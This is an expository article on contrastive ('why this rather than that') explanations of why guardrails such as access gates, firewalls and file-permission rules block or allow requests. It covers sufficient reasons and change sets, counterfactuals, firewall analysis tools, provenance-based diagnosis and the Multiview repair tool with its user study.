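# Contrastive explanations of why a safety filter blocked or permitted an action

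## What it means to explain a block by contrast

A guardrail, or safety filter, is any mechanism that allows or blocks a request, prompt or action before it takes effect. Firewalls, which forward some network packets and drop others, are guardrails. So are the systems that control who may open which file, and the classifiers (models trained to sort inputs into categories) that companies place in front of chatbots to stop harmful prompts. Some guardrails consist of rules that people wrote and can reread, while others are trained models, whose decisions can't be looked up in a list of rules.

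A guardrail can be overbroad, blocking things it should allow, or overnarrow, allowing things it should block. A single guardrail can be both, with different items. Engineers measure these faults with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the guardrail blocks, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful items that it allows. Suppose 1,000 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones reach a guardrail, which blocks 20 of the harmless and 45 of the harmful. Its false positive rate is 2 percent and its false negative rate is 10 percent. But because harmless requests are much more common, 20 of its 65 blocks (nearly a third) are of harmless requests.

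An administrator can use these rates to estimate how bad the problem is, but not to locate it. Correcting the guardrail requires finding out why it blocked a particular request rather than allowing it, or why it allowed a particular harmful request rather than blocking it. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this decision rather than that one?"

### Fact and foil

The idea of contrastive explanation comes from philosophy and psychology. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, held that why-questions always contain an implicit "rather than". The asker compares what happened, called the fact, with something else that could have happened, called the foil. A why-not question ("why did the gate not let me in?") states the foil explicitly. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of over 250 publications on how people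 explain things to each other, ranked this among the most important findings for computer scientists. He also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, because they think some why-questions express plain curiosity and have no foil. Questions about guardrails are rarely of that kind, since people tend to ask about a block when they expected the action to be permitted.

The choice of foil determines which causes count as an explanation. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to stock food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries that were just as dry. Both causes are real, but on Lipton's account the explanation is the cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil, which usually means that it was present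 in the first case and had no counterpart in the second.

"Allowed" is the only alternative to "blocked" in a guardrail's output, but it is too coarse a foil to be of much use. Miller relays Lipton's argument that asking "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for every cause of P, and a contrast is meant to avoid such a long answer. In practice, the foil tends to be narrower. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Someone whose request is blocked likewise tends to have a particular success in mind. They may want to know why the system allowed a colleague's request but not theirs, or why it blocked them today after allowing them yesterday.

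Listeners usually have to guess the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, gave 200 people fifteen short scenarios with questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" One group picked the contrast that the questioner meant (Sally rather than Frank, opening the window rather than leaving it shut, or opening it rather than turning on the air conditioning). Other groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils (0.82, against 0.58 for what could happen next and 0.62 for closeness). The link was weaker in four language models. Those judgments accounted for 67 percent of the variation in people's choices of foil, but only 37 percent in GPT-5.2 and 3 percent in the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Someone who writes a denial message in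 advance has to guess the foil for all its readers at once.

Once the foil is fixed, it narrows the full explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, including one that fetches its staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors, one of which is that a colleague was absent from her office. Adding "instead of a colleague's card" reduces the answer to two factors: the agent had a card, and it preferred using its own. In a study with human participants, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers. But he found no clear benefit from giving an explanation, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. These results don't justify assuming that an explanation helps because it is short.

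### The payroll gate

For concreteness, take a small gate that a company might put in front of its internal systems. It has three lines:

- Contractor rule: deny if the requester is a contractor and the resource is payroll.
- Device rule: deny if the device is unmanaged, meaning that the company's IT staff do not administer it.
- Otherwise, allow.

The gate checks its rules from the top and stops at the first one that matches the request. At 22:00, a contractor on an unmanaged laptop requests access to payroll, and the gate denies the request. Which of the four facts about the request (role, resource, device and hour) explain the denial?

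One kind of answer is a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of facts about a request that forces the decision whatever the other facts are. The contractor's request is *r*, and the gate's decision on any request *x* is *G(x)*. A set *S* of facts about *r* is sufficient if *G(x)* = deny for every *x* that agrees with *r* on all the facts in *S*. It is a sufficient reason if it is sufficient and removing any one fact would make it insufficient.

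Start with role and resource. Any contractor who asks for payroll triggers the contractor rule, on any device and at any hour, so {role, resource} is sufficient. Neither fact is enough alone, because contractors can open, say, the staff wiki from a managed laptop, and employees can open payroll from one. The device needs no partner: an unmanaged device leads to a denial no matter who asks for what. The denial therefore has two sufficient reasons, {role, resource} and {device}. ("Smallest" here means that no member is redundant, which is why a pair and a single fact can both qualify.)

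The other kind of answer starts from the foil and gives a change set, which is a minimal set of facts that can reverse the decision if changed. In the same notation, *C* is a change set if some request *x* with *G(x)* = allow agrees with *r* on every fact outside *C*, and no smaller part of *C* has this property. There are eight cases to check if the hour stays at 22:00, the alternative to a contractor is an employee, and the alternative to payroll is the wiki.

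| Facts altered | Resulting request | Decision | Line that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | contractor, payroll, unmanaged | deny | contractor rule |
| role | employee, payroll, unmanaged | deny | device rule |
| resource | contractor, wiki, unmanaged | deny | device rule |
| device | contractor, payroll, managed | deny | contractor rule |
| role, resource | employee, wiki, unmanaged | deny | device rule |
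| role, device | employee, payroll, managed | allow | otherwise |
| resource, device | contractor, wiki, managed | allow | otherwise |
| role, resource, device | employee, wiki, managed | allow | otherwise |

No single change would lift the block, but either of two pairs would, so the change sets are {role, device} and {resource, device}. Each matches a foil the contractor might have in mind. If she is comparing her request with that of an employee who opened payroll that evening on a managed laptop, the difference is role and device. If she is comparing it with her own visit to the wiki yesterday on a managed laptop, the difference is resource and device.

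The sufficient reasons and the change sets determine each other. Every change set must include at least one fact from every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still force the denial. Conversely, if a set includes a fact from every sufficient reason, the facts outside it contain no complete reason and so do not force a denial, which means some choice of values for the facts inside it would get the request allowed. Mathematicians call a set that shares a member with every set in a collection a hitting set of that collection. The change sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. In the payroll gate, a set that includes a fact from both {device} and {role, resource} must contain the device and either the role or the resource, which gives the two change sets without the table.

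Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved this duality for classifiers in general. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces it back to Raymond Reiter's work of 1987 on diagnosis, the problem of finding which parts of a system are at fault. (Formal papers call sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and, somewhat confusingly, reserve the term "contrastive explanation" for change sets.)

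In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), Ignatiev and Marques-Silva describe the same structure in ordered rule lists like this gate. In one of their examples, which has five features, features 1 and 2 together force the decision, feature 3 forces it alone, and features 4 and 5 have no effect. They also proved that finding even one sufficient reason for such a list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every list. On lists of practical size, however, general-purpose logic solvers found explanations very efficiently and could usually find all of them.

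The late hour plays no part in the decision, though the contractor may well suspect it does. It appears in none of the sufficient reasons and none of the change sets. This agreement holds beyond the example, since *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) contains a general result that a fact belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some change set.

### Why the gate let something through

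When a guardrail is too narrow, the question is instead why the gate allowed a request rather than blocking it. A single deny rule is enough to block a request, so the gate allows one only if no deny rule fires. The answer must therefore give, for each deny rule, a fact that kept it from firing.

Suppose the contractor opens the wiki from a managed laptop. The contractor rule did not fire because the resource was not payroll, and the device rule did not fire because the laptop was managed. The only sufficient reason is {resource, device}, and the change sets are {resource} and {device}, since changing either one would lead to a denial. Now suppose a colleague has copied the payroll table into a folder labeled "finance archive", and the contractor opens that folder. The gate allows it for the same reason as before, but here the explanation exposes a gap, because the contractor rule depends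 on the resource's label, which was wrong.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses this logic in its running example, but notes that while changing the facts in a change set can reverse the decision, not every change will. If the contractor rule also covered interns, changing the role from contractor to intern would not reverse the decision. The paper therefore defines a stricter kind of explanation, which gives the new values, lists the facts that must stay the same, and guarantees the reversal whatever the other facts are. For the wiki request, such an explanation would say that if the resource is changed to payroll and the role remains contractor, the gate will deny the request on any device. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves that no method can, for every classifier and every input,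 return an answer that consists only of facts from that input and also guarantee that any change to those facts reverses the decision.

### Counterfactuals and traces

A counterfactual explanation gives the new values that a change set leaves open. It is a specific changed input that would have received the other decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells him that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Under the paper's definition, all other variables stay constant and the change is ideally as small as possible. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier searches for much the same thing. For the contractor, one counterfactual is a request for payroll at 22:00 from an employee on a managed laptop.

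Strictly speaking, contrastive and counterfactual questions differ. *Why This and Not That* (Geibinger, 2025) separates "why P, but not Q?", which concerns something that happened, from the hypothetical "had H been true, Q would have followed". *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when a decision has only two possible outcomes. Most guardrails either block or permit an input, so an example of an input that would have been permitted is a good answer to why this one was blocked.

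More importantly, a counterfactual differs from a trace, which is a record of the rule that fired. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on external facts, without describing the system's internal logic. A trace shows part of that logic. The trace for the contractor's request contains only the contractor rule, because the gate stopped there. If she relies on the trace and gets her role changed, the device rule will still block her request. Wachter and colleagues describe a similar problem in MYCIN, an early rule-based program for identifying bacteria, where an organism that fails the conditions of one rule may still receive the same classification.

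Traces can also include unnecessary facts. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give a list of rules in which the rule that fires tests four facts, though two of them are enough to determine the decision. Unlike a counterfactual, however, a trace shows which line of the policy someone could edit.

### Changing the request or changing the rule

Recourse is a change the denied person can make, without asking for something else, that gets the request allowed. Repair is a change to the guardrail itself. An employee on an unmanaged laptop who wants payroll has recourse, because she can fetch a managed one. An explanation can also propose a change that does not get the request allowed. The contractor has no recourse, because the change set {resource, device} would mean giving up on payroll, and {role, device} would mean becoming an employee, which she does not control. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering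 several counterfactuals, because a single one may depend on facts that are correct and that the person cannot alter. That does not help the contractor, since neither change set is of any use to her.

They also list contesting a decision as an aim of explanation, alongside understanding it and obtaining a different one in future. Contesting is the aim that leads to repair. Suppose the contractor is an auditor the company hired to check the payroll. The gate is then too broad, and an administrator who relies on the trace might delete the contractor rule. That would change only one of the eight cases in the table, a contractor asking for payroll on a managed laptop. The device rule would still block the auditor's request. Deleting the device rule instead would be worse, because it would permit three requests that are now denied, all from unmanaged devices, and the auditor's request would still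 be denied.

Adding an exception for auditors to the contractor rule and giving this auditor a managed laptop works because the two changes together deal with both sufficient reasons. This solution combines repair with recourse. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, also connect explanations with repair. They suggest that when a software agent that plans under permissions and obligations disappoints its user, an explanation could show what to change in the agent.

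### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. Suppose the contractor was told at 22:00 that her request was denied because payroll closes at 20:00. She would find this believable, but it is false, and the same request at 10:00 would also fail. A note that payroll data are confidential would be unhelpful in a different way. Miller would call it a justification, which explains why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. He also observes that an explainer who mainly wants to win trust may do better with a convincing account than with the true cause. This is a reason to check whether explanations are true rather than judge them by how convincing they are.

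"Your device is unmanaged" is a harder case. An unmanaged device is a sufficient reason for denial, but the gate stopped at the contractor rule and never checked the device, so the explanation is not strictly faithful to this run. The contractor still needs to know about her device, because the trace, though faithful, doesn't show her how to get access.

If the gate uses written rules, anyone who can rerun it can settle such questions by changing the hour or the device and checking the result. A trained classifier can also be rerun, but it has no list of rules from which to work out every sufficient reason. When a language model explains its own refusal, the explanation is more generated text and may have little to do with what led to the refusal.

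## Finding the firewall rule that stops a packet

A firewall blocks or permits packets, the small units in which computers send data over a network. Each packet has a header that gives the sender's and destination's addresses, the protocol and a port number, which indicates the kind of service (80 for the web, 25 for mail). An administrator writes a list of rules about these fields. As in the payroll gate, the firewall applies the first rule that matches, so a rule's effect depends on every rule above it. With a thousand rules, it is hard to tell by reading the list which one stopped a given packet.

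### Rules that match and rules that apply

Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, in *The Margrave Tool for Firewall Analysis* (2010), describe a program that answers such questions from the configuration alone, without sending any packets. One of their examples has four rules for traffic from outside:

- Line 9: deny everything from 10.1.1.2, a blacklisted address.
- Line 10: permit web traffic to the web server.
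- Line 12: permit mail to the mail server.
- Line 14: deny everything.

A packet from the blacklisted address meets the conditions of both line 9 and line 14, which every packet meets. In Margrave's terms, both rules match the packet, but only line 9 applies, because a rule applies when it matches and no earlier rule does. The difference matters for repair because if the administrator deleted line 9, line 10 would apply to the blacklisted sender's web requests and let them in, while line 14 would still stop most of the sender's other packets.

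Margrave works by scenario finding. The administrator types a condition, such as "the filter denies the packet and the packet comes from 10.1.1.2", and Margrave returns scenarios, which are concrete combinations of header values that meet the condition. To find them, it translates the rules into logical formulas, combines these with the condition and runs a solver to find values that make the whole formula true. The administrator can also ask which rules apply in at least one scenario. For packets from the blacklisted address, only line 9 applies, so line 14 never handles them.

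If the solver finds no scenario, then no such packet exists, provided the search covered enough addresses, ports and other objects. Most firewall questions have the form "is there a packet such that...", and for these Margrave can calculate how many objects are enough. For some questions about every host on a network it can't, and it warns that its list of scenarios may be incomplete.

### The manager who could not reach the web

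Nelson and colleagues' main example is based on a problem from a networking forum. A small company has two firewalls in a row. The inner one separates the office from the company's public servers, and the outer one separates those servers from the internet. The manager is supposed to be the only person who can browse the web. The inner firewall permits all web traffic from the office, and the outer one has these rules for packets on their way out:

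- Line 16: deny everything to one blacklisted outside host.
- Line 18: deny port 23, which is used for an old form of remote login.
- Line 19: permit web traffic from 192.168.1.2, the manager's computer.
- Line 21: deny everything.

Despite line 19, the manager can't open any website. The administrator asks Margrave which rules apply when a packet from 192.168.1.2 enters the inner firewall, bound for port 80 on an outside host other than the blacklisted one, and one of the two firewalls stops it. Margrave returns line 21 of the outer firewall.

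This answer is faithful but not very useful. Line 21 stops any packet that the earlier rules haven't handled, so the administrator learns only that the permit rule failed to match. The administrator needs to know why line 21 applied rather than line 19, which is the foil here.

To answer it, the administrator asks for one complete scenario, which shows the packet entering the inner firewall with the source address 192.168.1.2 and leaving with 10.1.1.1. The inner firewall performs network address translation, replacing the source address of every packet from the office with one of its own. The manager's packet therefore reaches the outer firewall without the address that line 19 requires.

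Each configuration looks reasonable on its own. Someone who checked only the outer firewall would correctly conclude that it permits web traffic from 192.168.1.2, but no packet with that address ever reaches it. The manager cannot get around this, because the inner firewall would overwrite any other office address too.

### Checking a repair before installing it

The obvious repair is to replace the manager's address in line 19 with the translated one. Nelson (2010) works through this repair in the master's thesis *Margrave*, on a slightly different version of the network. The edit lets the manager browse the web, which the original rules wrongly blocked. But it also wrongly lets everyone else browse, because packets from employees and contractors leave the inner firewall with the same translated address as the manager's, and the outer firewall cannot distinguish them.

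Change-impact analysis lists every packet whose outcome an edit would alter, before the administrator installs the edit. If *G* is the old list of rules and *G′* the new one, these are the packets *x* for which *G(x)* and *G′(x)* differ. In Margrave, the administrator asks for every packet that the old rules permit and the new ones do not, or the reverse. In Nelson's example, the result has "any" as the source address, where the administrator expected only the manager's computer.

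An ordinary test would have missed the problem, because the administrator would have checked whether the manager could reach the web, and the manager could. As Nelson points out, the property that mattered was that only the manager could. To verify that directly, the administrator would have had to think in advance of checking that everyone else was blocked. With change-impact analysis, the administrator only has to recognize an unwelcome entry in the list.

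In the repair that works, the inner firewall blocks web traffic from everyone except the manager, which it can do because packets still have their original addresses there. The outer firewall then permits all web traffic from the translated address. A second change-impact analysis found no unintended effects.

The analysis can also show that an edit has no effect. In the four-rule example, Nelson and colleagues add a rule just above line 14 that denies web requests from the blacklisted address. No packet's outcome changes, because line 9 already stops those requests. The tool's manual, *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* by Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, describes a COMPARE command that runs the whole comparison on two versions of a policy.

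Microsoft's "rule impact analyzer" simulates new rules against a network's existing traffic. It marks a path as "cannot be determined" if the data it needs are missing. Its check is weaker than Margrave's, which covers every possible packet. If the contractors had never tried to browse the web, the traffic data would presumably contain no such requests, and the analyzer would have no path to flag.

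### Packets that should not have passed

The same queries, with "permit" in place of "deny", work when a guardrail is too narrow. Nelson and colleagues use Margrave to check whether the four-rule filter permits any packet from the blacklisted address, and find that it does not. If it did, the administrator could display the offending packets and check which permit rule applied to them.

Marmorstein and Kearns, in *Assisted Firewall Policy Repair Using Examples and History* (2007), describe a firewall that accepts packets it should drop. An untrusted research network is supposed to send only SSH traffic (encrypted remote login), and only to one neighboring network. Rule 4 drops everything from the research network, but rule 2, which comes earlier, accepts anything addressed to a certain external server. The administrator uses their tool, ITVal, to check the assertion that the firewall drops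 all non-SSH packets from the research network. ITVal reports that the assertion fails and gives a counterexample: a packet from 192.168.2.1 to port 25 on the external server, arriving on the interface eth1. Only rule 2 mentions eth1, so the administrator knows to check that rule and can correct the fault by moving it below rule 4.

Wrongly permitted packets are in one respect easier to explain here than wrongly blocked ones. If a list denies by default, a packet can pass only because some permit rule applied to it, and that rule is a natural place to start. A wrongly blocked packet may have met nothing but the default. (The payroll gate, which allows by default, has this difficulty the other way round.)

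Marmorstein and Kearns found that ITVal's "rule history", which lists all the rules that match the packets violating an assertion, can omit the faulty rule. In one example, an administrator means to accept SSH traffic to addresses beginning 192.168.2 but types 192.186.2. The firewall drops the legitimate packets, and the history contains only the default because the mistyped rule does not match them. They solve this by grouping all addresses that the firewall treats alike. The mistyped addresses then appear as an unexpected group, and that group's history includes the faulty rule.

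They leave the choice of repair to the administrator. They argue that full automation is impossible because the same behavior may be wrong on one network and right on another. However, researchers have since automated parts of the task for access rules.

### Tests on real configurations

Nelson and colleagues tried Margrave on two further problems from help forums. In one, a server's owner complained that the server could receive visitors but not open connections to the internet, and suspected address translation. Margrave showed that the server's requests got out but the firewall dropped the replies. The filter admitted incoming packets only to ports 20, 21, 23 and 80, whereas replies to a web request go to a temporary port, 1024 or higher. One suggestion on the forum was to admit all traffic from port 80. That would restore the connection, but a sender can forge the source port, so the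 filter might let in packets it should block.

The other post concerned two parts of an office network that could not communicate. The queries showed that the filter let the packets through but the router then sent them to the wrong next address, so a missing packet does not prove that a filter blocked it.

Margrave led to a repair in both cases, but Nelson and colleagues wrote the queries themselves. A user would need to know enough about firewalls to think of the right questions, and the second case took a series of them. The tests are good evidence that the scenarios point to real causes, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary administrator would find those causes.

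Their largest test used a company's working firewall with 1,108 filtering rules. Of these, 900 were superfluous, meaning they never applied to any packet because earlier rules had already decided what to do with it. At least 270 of the superfluous rules were wholly or partly overshadowed by a rule with the opposite decision, so someone who read one of them alone could believe the opposite of what the firewall did. The figures shocked the company's administrators.

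On this firewall, Margrave took 1.6 seconds to determine whether a packet from a given address could pass, and 23 seconds to also identify the rules responsible. A change-impact query took 3 seconds, or 24 with the responsible rules. These times are short enough for everyday use, though Margrave was slower than other firewall analyzers and its designers expected it to scale poorly to large networks of firewalls. It also largely ignores state, such as a firewall's memory of earlier connections.

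Batfish, a current open-source tool, answers many of the same questions. For each packet it returns the filter's name, the decision, the line responsible and a trace of the lines that matched. Its documentation includes these results:

| Question | Packet in the answer | Decision | Line returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a sample computer reach the name server? | from 10.10.10.1 | permit | 660, which permits 10.10.10.0/24 |
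| Does the filter deny any computer in that group? | from 10.10.10.42 | deny | 460, which denies 10.10.10.42 |
| Can a web request cross from one zone to another? | from 10.114.64.1 | deny | "no-match" |

The notation 10.10.10.0/24 stands for the 256 addresses that begin with 10.10.10. A test of one address suggested that all of them could reach the name server, and only a search of all 256 found the exception. The first two rows make a good contrastive explanation because they show two nearly identical packets and the line that accounts for their different outcomes.

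Batfish can also search for packets that a filter wrongly permits. In the documentation's example, it searches for any permitted traffic between two zones other than an allowed file-sharing service, and finds none. That guarantee covers only the single source address searched. Another query lists lines that can never apply, the earlier lines that block them, and whether the two have opposite decisions. It would list rules like the 270 in the company firewall.

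The last row of the table, "no-match", is less helpful. This is the manager's problem again. The packet failed because no rule matched it, so there is no line to inspect.

### Explaining why nothing arrived

Wu, Zhao and colleagues address such absences in *Diagnosing Missing Events in Distributed Systems with Negative Provenance* (2014). They surveyed two months of posts on three mailing lists about network problems and software bugs. In 67 of the 94 posts about diagnosis, the first symptom was that something good, such as a reply, had not happened.

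The provenance of an event is the tree of causes that led to it. A program can build this tree by keeping a log and working backward from the event, but an absent event leaves nothing in the log from which to start. Negative provenance instead looks for all the ways in which the event could have happened, and explains why none of them did. Wu and colleagues' system, called Y! (for "Why not?"), handles a missing item as follows:

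- If it is a setting or an outside input, the explanation ends there, because nobody supplied it.
- If a rule on the same machine could have produced it, Y! takes each such rule and finds a condition that was not met.
- If it should have come from another machine, Y! checks every possible sender to see whether the message was never sent or failed to arrive in time.

Y! then repeats the procedure for each absence it has found. It stops at a missing setting or input, or at an event that did happen, whose causes it can trace in the ordinary way.

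Their main example comes from a software-defined network, in which a central program, the controller, installs forwarding rules in the switches. A web server has stopped receiving requests. Y! finds that the middle switch has no rule for sending web traffic to the server. The controller would have installed one if the switch had passed it a web packet that matched no existing rule, but this never happened. The controller had already responded to a name lookup by installing a rule so general that it also matched web packets and sent them elsewhere. The fault therefore depended on which kind of packet came first, and would have been hard to find by reading the controller's code.

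In nine test queries, the raw explanations contained between 55 and 386 events. Y! reduced them to between 4 and 24 items by removing inconsistent or irrelevant branches and merging long chains into single steps. No query took more than a third of a second. In one test case, a misconfigured firewall let internet users reach an internal database instead of the web server, and let internal users reach the web server instead of the database. Y! could explain both why the internal users got no reply and why the database was receiving connections from outside.

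Y!'s explanations are short partly because they leave out some failed conditions. If an event requires three conditions and none is met, any one failure is enough to explain the absence, so Y! reports only one, preferably the one with the shortest explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that making the event happen would require all three. Y! therefore gives a sufficient reason rather than a change set, and an administrator who repairs only the reported failure may find that the packet still does not arrive. Y! also has no information about what a program was supposed to do, so the operator has to judge which step in the causal chain is the mistake.

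### Comparing a failing packet with a working one

An operator who can point to a similar packet that got through already has a foil. *The Good, the Bad, and the Differences* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a method called differential provenance, which compares the causes of a failing event with those of a reference event that went as it should, such as the packet that got through, to find what made the difference.

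In their example, a company wants requests from an untrusted group of addresses to go to a server next to an inspection device, and all other requests to go to a second server. The untrusted group is 4.3.2.0/23, which contains 512 addresses, but the operator typed 4.3.2.0/24, which covers only the first half. A request from 4.3.2.1 goes to the first server, as intended, but one from 4.3.3.1 goes to the second. The mistyped rule is in effect a guardrail that is too narrow, because requests from half of the untrusted addresses go uninspected.

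The tree of causes has 201 events for the failing request and 156 for the working one. Listing every difference between the trees gives 278 events, more than either tree contains. After the faulty rule, the two requests pass through different switches and match different rules, so almost all later events differ.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, DiffProv, avoids this by undoing the first difference and replaying what comes after:

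1. It follows each tree back to the outside event that set it off, here the arrival of each request.
2. It works out how values in the good tree depend on that first event. This lets it calculate what the equivalent of each later step would be for the failing request.
3. It moves forward through both trees until an expected equivalent is missing. Here the rule for untrusted addresses handled the working request but not the failing one.
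4. It uses the good tree to find a change of settings that would supply the missing step, applies the change to a copy of the network, and replays the failing request. It repeats the process until the two trees are equivalent.

DiffProv then returns the changes it made, in this case a single change to the mistyped rule. The algorithm may change settings but not the incoming packet, so it looks for a repair rather than recourse, in the terms used for the payroll gate. Its answer is not always the smallest possible, because it considers only how the good tree produced each step.

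The table gives the number of events in each kind of explanation for four of the test cases.

| Case | Working packet | Failing packet | Plain difference | DiffProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped address group | 156 | 201 | 278 | 1 |
| Two controllers with conflicting rules | 156 | 156 | 238 | 1 |
| Expired rule | 156 | 201 | 74 | 1 |
| Copy of Stanford University's network | 75 | 67 | 108 | 1 |

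The most demanding case, Stanford, used an emulated network with 16 routers, 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules, in which one faulty entry dropped all packets to a certain group of addresses. Chen and colleagues added 20 other faulty rules and heavy background traffic, and DiffProv still identified the right entry. Its advantage over tools that look for anomalies or recent changes is that it examines only what is causally connected to the two packets. Chen's team, like Wu's, measured usability by the size and correctness of the output and did not test whether operators repaired networks faster with DiffProv.

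The method also depends on having a suitable reference. Chen and colleagues found 64 network problems on a mailing list. Of these, 45 came with an event that could serve as a reference, though 10 of those events had occurred on someone else's network. When they gave DiffProv ten randomly chosen references, it failed every time, but its error messages showed what was wrong with each choice.

A plausible but wrong reference is more dangerous, because DiffProv looks for a change that makes the network treat the two packets alike, even if they should be treated differently. An administrator who used the manager's web request as the reference for a contractor's blocked request could get an edit that lets the contractor through. Chen and colleagues advise operators to inspect each proposed change before applying it, and a change-impact analysis would show who else the change lets in.

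## Repairing access rules after a wrongful denial

On a file server or a website, the guardrail is a set of rules about which users may read, change or run which files. When the rules wrongly deny a legitimate user, the user complains and a system administrator has to edit the rules. Many edits would allow the request, including switching the rules off altogether, but most would also allow requests that should stay blocked, so the administrator needs an edit that allows this request and little else.

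Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, found that administrators often grant too much access. Many of the security misconfigurations they studied came from trial and error, which they attribute largely to denial messages that give too little information to identify the cause. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that 38.1 percent of the cases in Xu and colleagues' study introduced a security misconfiguration.

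Trial and error tends to produce rules that are too permissive, because the administrator loosens something, retries the denied request and stops when it succeeds. An edit that opens the whole server also makes the request succeed, and is more likely than the right edit to do so on the first try.

Online advice makes this worse. For one denial by Apache, a widely used web server program, the forum answer with the most votes was to disable Apache's access control completely. Another common problem is a missing "execute" permission, which Unix systems require on every folder above a file before a program can reach the file. If the web server lacks this permission on one folder, the secure repair is to grant it there, but forums commonly suggest a command that gives every user full rights to everything below the home directory.

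Better denial messages are one remedy. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, by the same researchers, presents SecLog, a tool that adds missing denial messages to server programs and more relevant details to existing ones. Shen (2022) reports in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* that Apache's developers accepted one resulting patch, which adds the file name and the attempted action to a message.

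### Several repairs for one denial

Even when a message names the right rule, someone must still decide how to change it. Shen and colleagues built Multiview for this problem. It takes a denied request and reports the possible repairs. In one of their examples, Alice belongs to the groups "sales" and "sales managers". She requests a page of sales statistics, but the web server shows that page only to the group "admin".

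Multiview first locates the cause, working on a copy of the system. A web request must pass the web server's own rules and then the operating system's file permissions. Multiview switches off all the checks in one of these components and replays the request. If the request still fails, it rules that component out. To find the responsible file or folder, it tests each one while granting full access to all the others. Finally, it tests each rule by removing every other rule for that file or folder and replaying the request.

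Switching off one check at a time can miss the cause of a denial when two checks would each block the request. At the payroll gate, switching off either rule leaves the other to block the contractor, so someone who tried only this would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible. Leaving only one rule on at a time would show that each is sufficient to block her. Multiview uses this more reliable test for folders and rules. It tests whole components by switching them off one at a time, so it could miss the cause when the web server and the file system would both deny the request.

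Next, Multiview generates changes that would allow the request. It can relax the rules on the subject (by giving the user another role), on the action (by granting more rights over the same object) or on the object (by writing a new rule for that file or folder). For Alice it lists four options:

- Add Alice to the admin group.
- Let sales managers see the page.
- Let everyone in sales see the page.
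- Let Alice alone see the page.

When a request must satisfy several rules at once, each repair option combines one change for every rule that fails. When satisfying any one rule is enough, each option needs only one change.

Multiview discards options that grant more access than necessary. For example, if execute permission on a folder is enough, it drops the option of granting both execute and read permission. Let *R(c)* be the set of all combinations of user, action and object that a configuration *c* permits. Then *c₁* counts as at least as secure as *c₂* if *R(c₁)* is a subset of *R(c₂)*.

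This order is only partial, because often neither set contains the other. Adding Alice to the admin group gives one person access to many things, while admitting sales managers gives many people access to one page. Multiview keeps both options and leaves the choice to the administrator. It also keeps the exception for Alice alone alongside the option for all of sales, although the exception permits less. This is sensible because, if every sales manager is supposed to see the page, an exception for Alice would leave her colleagues wrongly blocked.

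Finally, Multiview shows the side effects of each option by replaying requests before and after the edit, a form of change-impact analysis. Shen and colleagues tried this on a university department's course website with 296,036 files and folders. Testing every combination of user, action and object would have taken 5.05 billion requests per option. Multiview replayed only the requests that an edit could affect, which came to 18,348 for three options together, and finished in 29 seconds.

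Shen and colleagues also reproduced 112 real denials from forums and mailing lists. Multiview diagnosed 89 of them and found between one and ten options for each. More than half of the 23 failures involved components Multiview did not cover.

### Testing the report on administrators

Multiview is one of the few tools in this field that have been tested on their intended users. Shen and colleagues recruited 11 professionals and 9 computer science graduate students to solve five problems based on real cases. Participants worked in a virtual machine with access to the logs and configuration files, and could use search engines. Each received Multiview's report for two or three of the problems, so every problem had ten answers with the report and ten without. A security expert judged whether each repair was safe.

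| Problem | Insecure repairs without report | Insecure repairs with report |
|---|---|---|
| User is in the wrong Unix group | 0% | 0% |
| Server cannot pass through a folder | 50% | 0% |
| User is not in the group that the server's rules require | 70% | 10% |
| User's address is wrongly on a block list | 60% | 0% |
| Rules misuse a logical operator | 40% | 0% |
| All problems | 44% | 2% |

In all, participants made 22 insecure repairs in 50 answers without the report and one in 50 with it. The report also cut the average time by 62 percent, even though it gave participants more to read. It made no difference to security in the Unix group problem, which was simple enough that nobody made an insecure repair either way.

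In the server group problem, a student volunteer cannot open this year's graduate applications because only admissions officers have access to them. Four participants without the report added the volunteer to the officers' group, whose members can also read financial records in other folders. Only one participant with the report made an insecure repair. It was the same mistake, and that participant had ignored the section on side effects, which would have shown the problem.

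In the folder problem, the server had already logged the cause as "search permissions are missing on a component of the path". This explanation was accurate but didn't name the folder, and it wasn't enough to lead three participants without the report to a narrow repair. They searched for the message online and copied commands that let every user on the machine pass through all the folders concerned.

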